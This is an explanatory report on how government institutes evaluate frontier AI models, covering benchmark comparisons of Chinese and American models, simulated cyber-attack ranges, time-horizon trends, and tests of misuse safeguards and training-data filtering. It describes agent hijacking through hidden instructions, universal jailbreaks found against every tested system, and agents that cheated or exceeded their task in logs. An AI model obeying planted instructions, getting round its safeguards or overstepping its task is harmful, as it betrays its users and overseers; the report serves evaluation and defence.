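Two evaluators can test the same model on the same public questions and get different scores. CAISI warns that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budget. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the Chinese series, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt the developer recommends. The model scored about 21% on one hacking benchmark in CAISI's July 2026 report, and 24% in the joint British and American assessment published days later.

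CAISI has been writing common guidance to make such differences smaller, or at least visible. Its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, went out for public comment in early 2026. It covers choosing the objective and the benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for their analysis, according to NIST. For example, they would decide whether a score should describe performance on just the 100 questions asked or on thousands of similar ones. In the second case the score needs a wider margin of error, because another 100 questions would have given a different result.

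The International Network has been working on the same problem, and in February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI capabilities. Members had discussed the subject with industry representatives at their San Diego meeting. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says it reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft guidance. The list is advisory, and members can still test in their own way.

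Their methods still differ. On its short cyber tasks, UK AISI allows five attempts with up to 2.5 million tokens each. A token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI sets a limit of one million "weighted" tokens, where tokens the model writes count in full and tokens it reads count for much less. Each method is reasonable for ranking models within one institute's tests, but a 40% score from UK AISI is not equivalent to a 40% score from CAISI.

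### The American assessments of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI released the first in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

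The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that it abandons the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

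An assessment two months later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, has more detail on method. These are some of its scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
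| PortBench (private) | rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software problems | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | school competition problems | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

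By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. V4 Pro does well on most of the public tests but falls behind on the two that CAISI either kept out of training data or believes are absent from it. Contamination could explain this, or DeepSeek may have concentrated on the skills that well-known benchmarks test. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public teaching platform. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the puzzles.

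To turn a table like this into a single estimate, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's eight-month lag by comparing it with American models of similar ability on this scale.

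This method gives each model one number, although models have different strengths. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, with three. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science would find a much smaller gap than eight months.

V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessors. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar enough in ability and price, and added up what each cost to run on tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. Comparing the cost of completed tasks is fairer than comparing advertised prices per token, because models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task.

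CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, also after the reported halt to such publications. It judged that the model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and in cyber-attack ability it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was more secure than other Chinese models. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software.

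The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed six days later and covered only cyber-attacks. The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model receives a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores as 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 also trailed them on a cyber range, a simulated network. NIST warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

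### How far open-weight models trail

The UK institute measured the gap because it determines how long network defenders have to repair weak systems before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. This matters because nobody can monitor an open-weight model's users or cut them off.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's performance on longer simulated attacks. The institute treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and a model may stall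 in them because it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber, which matches the British estimate for short tasks. This agreement is reassuring, but the British and American institutes work together and share some tools, so their results are less independent than they look.

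The answer for general ability depends more on the benchmark. The British institute's trends report found a gap of four months on a widely followed index of public benchmarks and eight months on tests of long software tasks. One of its explanations is that trailing developers may optimise more heavily for well-known tests. Kimi K3 may be an example. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index in July 2026, the month it scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth on the index.

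A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. The open-weight models that UK AISI tested were catching up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. The institute doesn't claim that open-weight models will reproduce those jumps on the same schedule. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

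The cheaper models may matter to attackers even when they are weaker. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full run on one simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make dozens of attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although V4 Pro got less far on average.

### Measurement or trade policy?

The main criticism of CAISI's assessments is that they serve American trade policy. In the first release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which goes well beyond what benchmark scores can establish. His department promotes American exports and restricts what other countries can buy. CAISI also counted Chinese government narratives in the models' answers but not American ones.

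Chinese commentators make a broader version of the charge. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries an introduction by the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* to a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The journal argues that the supposed security threats ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. Its target is the think tank rather than CAISI, but the report bears on CAISI's work because it recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Assessments would be hard to do well on that schedule, and they could easily be used in a trade dispute.

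CAISI's reply on V4 Pro is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek looked bad. To rule out faults in its set-up, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test, and did the same on two tests for GLM-5.2. Other researchers can download the models and repeat the public benchmarks. Not all the findings favour the United States. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

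These are good reasons to trust the scores, and the British results on cyber support them. They don't answer the complaint about which models get public evaluations. Chinese models get them because the President's plan asks for it, while CAISI's tests of unreleased American models mostly stay between the government and the developer. CAISI also chose how to weight its subjects, and outsiders can't check its private software test, on which V4 Pro did poorly. A reader can reasonably accept that Chinese models trail on hard cyber and software tasks without accepting that the overall gap is eight months, or that it is a reason not to buy them.

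## Simulated cyber-attacks and other long tasks for AI agents

Question sets measure what a model can write in one answer, but breaking into a network takes many steps, and each step depends on what the attacker learned from earlier ones. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators give it a task and check whether it finishes. UK AISI has published most of the government evidence from such tests, mainly on cyber-attacks.

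### What makes up an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation needs:

- an environment, meaning the computers, files and programs that the agent can act on, usually cut off from real systems;
- a goal in plain language, such as finding a protected piece of data;
- tools, such as a command line;
- a budget, which limits the tokens, time or money that the agent can use;
- an end state that a computer can check, such as whether the agent has obtained the protected data.

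The model reads the goal, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. It continues until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The software around the model, which evaluators call scaffolding, passes on the commands and keeps track of earlier work.

Scoring these tasks is more reliable than marking written answers, because the agent either has the data or doesn't. Evaluators still read the logs, which sometimes show that an agent cheated or went beyond its task. This is a lot of reading. For example, UK AISI tested seven models over 122 runs in one comparison of two simulated networks. UK AISI later released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

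The same design works for tasks other than hacking. UK AISI has a benchmark called RepliBench that tests the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself without human help, and another that tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments evaluators put them in. In October 2026 it reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

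### From short exercises to whole networks

The early cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Models have improved at them quickly. OpenAI's own scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that, according to UK AISI in April 2026, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

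High scores make an exercise less useful for telling the best models apart. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started by adapting short public exercises, but also found them unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began to build its own cyber ranges, with many machines and services.

In a typical cyber range, experts plant weaknesses and arrange them in a chain, so that exploiting one gives the agent what it needs to exploit the next. The agent starts with access to the network and has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. As of mid-2026, UK AISI said its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalise an agent for setting off alerts.

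### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, vulnerable networks by itself once it had access to them.

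OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in the institute's view, this means the gains were not limited to one family of models.

The average number of steps completed reflects partial progress, which is useful when most runs fail. But because the steps form a chain, an agent that gets stuck early isn't tested on the later ones. Mythos Preview failed to finish another range, which simulated an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so that failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

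Anthropic later gave the institute an updated version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* quotes the institute as saying that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases." That is plausible and matters to defenders who time their precautions to product launches, but ten runs of each version are weak evidence for it.

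The Wilson interval is a standard margin of error for a success rate measured on a small sample. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Both versions could have a true success rate of 45%.

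Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing the versions directly is fairer. If the versions were equally good and the nine successes fell among the 20 runs by chance, the updated version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The updated version is probably better, but chance is a reasonable explanation. The institute would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

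UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps with this problem. It keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

### Zero Energy

After April the institute built a series of harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to the target. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

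Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for controlling accounts. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that watches for malicious activity on individual machines. The agent starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. It has to gain administrative control of the research section, and it succeeds when it recovers the stored form of the chief administrator's password. The institute gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

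It tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and many headlines used that figure. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months the institute needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison does not show how quickly a human attacker would have got through.

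Small samples are less of a problem here because the results are lopsided. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, and for 11 in 11 it is 74% to 100%. These figures don't distinguish the two Astra models, although GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs. A mistake in the set-up affects every run in the same way, so more runs would not reveal it.

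The institute made such a mistake when a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but they in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold. The institute's own review had missed the error.

The technical report has many other caveats, and they push in different directions:

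| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the result as a guide to real attacks |
|---|---|
| Router error gave access to internal services | Overstates ability to break in from outside |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Overstates what users of the public version could do |
| No security team or other response to the attack, only automated protection | Overstates success against a network that people monitor |
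| Some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, switched off for technical reasons | Overstates |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Overstates for networks with the latest updates |
| Narrow goal of recovering one password record | Leaves hiding, keeping access and causing damage untested |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but also less to navigate |
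| Internet access switched off | Probably understates, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools |
| Limited budget and scaffolding, and no human guiding the agent | Understates |

The router error seems the most serious. The institute meant to test whether a model could get into a well-defended network and then move through it, and the error removed much of the first part of that test. Zero Energy is good evidence that the Astra models can get from a foothold to the most valuable part of such a network, but much weaker evidence that they can gain the foothold. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, says this distinction is easy to miss. It offers limited reassurance, because attackers often get their first access in other ways, such as with a stolen password. The next version of the range will have separate tests that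 start outside and inside the network.

The lack of a security team in the simulation matters almost as much. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give watchful defenders time to notice and respond. The NCSC treated the result as a reason for organisations to review their defences, but said it did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

The models' methods may be better evidence of their ability than their score. The institute reported that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in earlier ranges. The range had no planted route, so the models could not have succeeded just by recognising a familiar puzzle.

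"Critical" is the highest threshold for cyber-attack ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute said its results supported the rating. It seems well established that the attack was new and that the model was given only a high-level goal. It is more debatable whether Zero Energy was a properly hardened target, given the router error and the missing Windows protections.

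Other tests have a similar weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a previously unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, and wrote a working attack on it. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such attacks. With the sandbox on, the flaw alone would not have been enough to take over the browser.

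UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The two models that have solved it came out in September and November. Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Measuring progress from one test to the next requires a common scale.

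### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Time horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, so the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on Zero Energy is not a time horizon.

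To estimate one, evaluators collect tasks of different lengths, find out or estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and run the model on all of them. They then fit a curve to the results. A simple version is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with *h* = 4 and *b* = 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours, so a published horizon means little without its success rate.

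UK AISI first estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The yearly growth is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time:

- with eight months, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year;
- with 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

A model family that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach about 8 hours after two years on the slower trend and about 34 hours on the faster one. A defender planning two years ahead would prepare for unaided hacking that lasts a working day or most of a working week, depending on the trend.

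Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take human experts affect the length of the time horizons more than their trend. If experts took twice as long as the evaluators assumed on every task, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the evaluators misjudged long tasks by a different factor from short ones. This is possible because people rarely attempt the longest tasks under test conditions.

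UK AISI says that recent models exceeded both trends. One reason is probably that progress itself sped up. A doubling time is based on models already tested, so a few unusually strong releases can leave it out of date. Results on The Last Ones support this explanation, because no model had finished it before April 2026 and then models from two competing companies did so within weeks.

Limits in the measurements could also contribute. The institute calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, and the length of the longest tasks limits the horizon it can measure. If the longest task takes a person ten hours and a model solves every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. The estimated doubling time then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

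Extrapolation therefore needs care in both directions. On 1 December the institute said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That statement describes the evidence so far but doesn't explain why the pace would continue, and two estimates that became outdated so quickly are a poor basis for predicting a particular date.

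### Why a larger budget raises the score

An agent with a larger budget can try more approaches, check its work and recover from dead ends. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past an obstacle each time it tries something new, and the tries are independent. With the same model, the agent succeeds 10% of the time if it has one try and 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% of the time if it has ten. If its chance on each try is zero because it lacks the skill, a larger budget doesn't help.

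Real tries are not independent, because an agent often repeats the same mistake. The gains are therefore usually smaller than in this example, though they can still be large. UK AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. Mythos Preview kept improving on UK AISI's simulated attacks up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget the institute tested, so the results don't show where the improvement would stop.

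On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million that the institute allows for each attempt at its short cyber tasks. Even the $50 run probably used around 20 million. With the 2.5 million limit, the institute would almost certainly have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the range.

According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the institute advises always interpreting an estimate of cyber risk in light of the computing budget used to produce it. This applies to comparisons as well as single scores. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The gap between it and the Astra models is probably real, because the Astra models succeeded so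 consistently, but it may be smaller than it appears in the table.

UK AISI found that raising the token limit also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. If newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones do, a fixed low limit makes progress look slower than it is. That would give evaluators another reason to repeat old tests with larger budgets instead of comparing new results with earlier published ones.

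This is why the institute calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that the model can do at least that much under the test conditions, whereas a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that budget and those tools. The results can therefore understate what a model could do with more resources. But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run real network in several ways, so they can also overstate a model's chances against a company with a good security team.

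Choosing a realistic budget means judging who the attacker is likely to be. Almost any criminal could afford the median cost of $168, and a government could pay for thousands of attempts. These costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, whereas someone running an open-weight model would pay for computing power instead. Attacks are also getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra and solved the range for about 40% of the cost, so the same budget would buy roughly two and a half times as many attempts.

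## Tests of the safeguards against misuse

UK AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. To test such safeguards, evaluators act as attackers against the version of the system that customers will use, and record how much effort it takes to get help the developer has forbidden.

### The protections under test

Besides training a model to refuse certain requests, developers usually run classifiers, separate AI models that read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. They also monitor accounts so that they can ban people who keep making suspicious requests, and some check customers' identities so that a banned user can't open another account. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to measures that include filtering,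 monitoring, refusal training and phased access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Any of these safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. A model that refused everything would pass every test of whether it refuses harmful requests, so a fair test also has to count the harmless requests it turns down. An index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both kinds of refusal. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

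### Designing the test

In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, the institute recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State the requirement. For example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyber-attacks becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" carry them out with the model. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
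2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system altogether and the arrangements for keeping every safeguard effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as the results of red-teaming, scores on fixed sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards.
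5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement, and let third parties criticise the reasoning.

A template published with the principles turns them into specific questions for developers, which should make companies' evidence easier to compare. The five steps don't specify how to measure effort or how much effort is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to decide both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several of the paper's authors work at UK AISI, and its example follows an imaginary developer through the five steps.

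The attacker in the example has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of requests that such an attacker would need to make. The developer then pays red-teamers, who have at least the attacker's resources and usually much more skill, to get those requests answered. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the same model would give without safeguards.

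Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent, which is more informative than a success rate. One tester might get a single answer in the first hour and nothing more all week. Another might spend the week finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests, and then get all the requests answered at once. A success rate measured early in the week would make the second tester look like the smaller threat.

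Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts have little time left to look for weaknesses. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts estimate how long illegal methods would take, since the team can't use them.

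The developer must not train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, beyond the kind of routine repairs it will also make after launch. Otherwise the safeguards will be good at stopping those testers in particular, and the test will overstate how well they stop other people. The testers should be paid a lot for getting past the safeguards and have no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company.

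After a model is launched, far more people look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and they share what they find. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the test running while the model is in use, and let the red-teamers search for jailbreaks online or buy them, as a novice could. If the estimated risk were on course to exceed the limit, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

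### What UK AISI found

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute measured how strong the safeguards were by timing how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

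This is encouraging, but it comes from tests of two systems. The time to a first success depends partly on luck and on who is testing. Testers also gain experience between tests, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute counted whether the model complied, which doesn't show that the answers were correct or that a novice could have used them.

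Safeguards varied widely between companies. Among recent releases, some systems' safeguards could be broken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company put into its defences and which of its systems it chose to protect best. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

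The same model could also be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology. Companies sometimes build a monitoring model for only one kind of misuse. Requests with few legitimate uses are also easier to block. Cyber-attack requests are probably harder, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

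In 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it took the institute six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. That may be an improvement, because the institute had previously found safeguards much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, but the conditions of the two tests may have differed. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

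Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, the attacker's main cost is computing. The research organisation FAR.AI already measures cost in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in this test, but UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in models from both their developers.

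### Open-weight models and filtered training data

Most of these protections work only when the developer runs the model, so an open-weight model keeps only those built into its weights. Users can remove trained refusals with few resources, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people hold. Protections for such a model therefore have to survive attempts to change its weights.

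Filtering the training data is the most promising protection for open-weight models so far. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, describes language models trained without text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and their knowledge of the filtered subject stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. Stephen Casper of UK AISI, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Oxford release (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

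A second study, which UK AISI summarised on 26 October 2026, gives a more cautious picture. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are valuable in medicine, but they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and developers typically release their weights openly.

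The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks.

Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. Mutation prediction is scored from −1 to 1 by how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. At the largest size, the filter lowered the score by 0.124 on average. One family of viruses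 accounted for most of the losses, and performance on some other families hardly changed, so the average could make the filter seem more effective against a particular virus than it is.

Further training on the sequences that the filter had removed undid the protection, restoring nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end AI chip and cost $47–79. That model had 4.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took roughly three to six times as much computing to restore. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which the novice in the safety case could afford.

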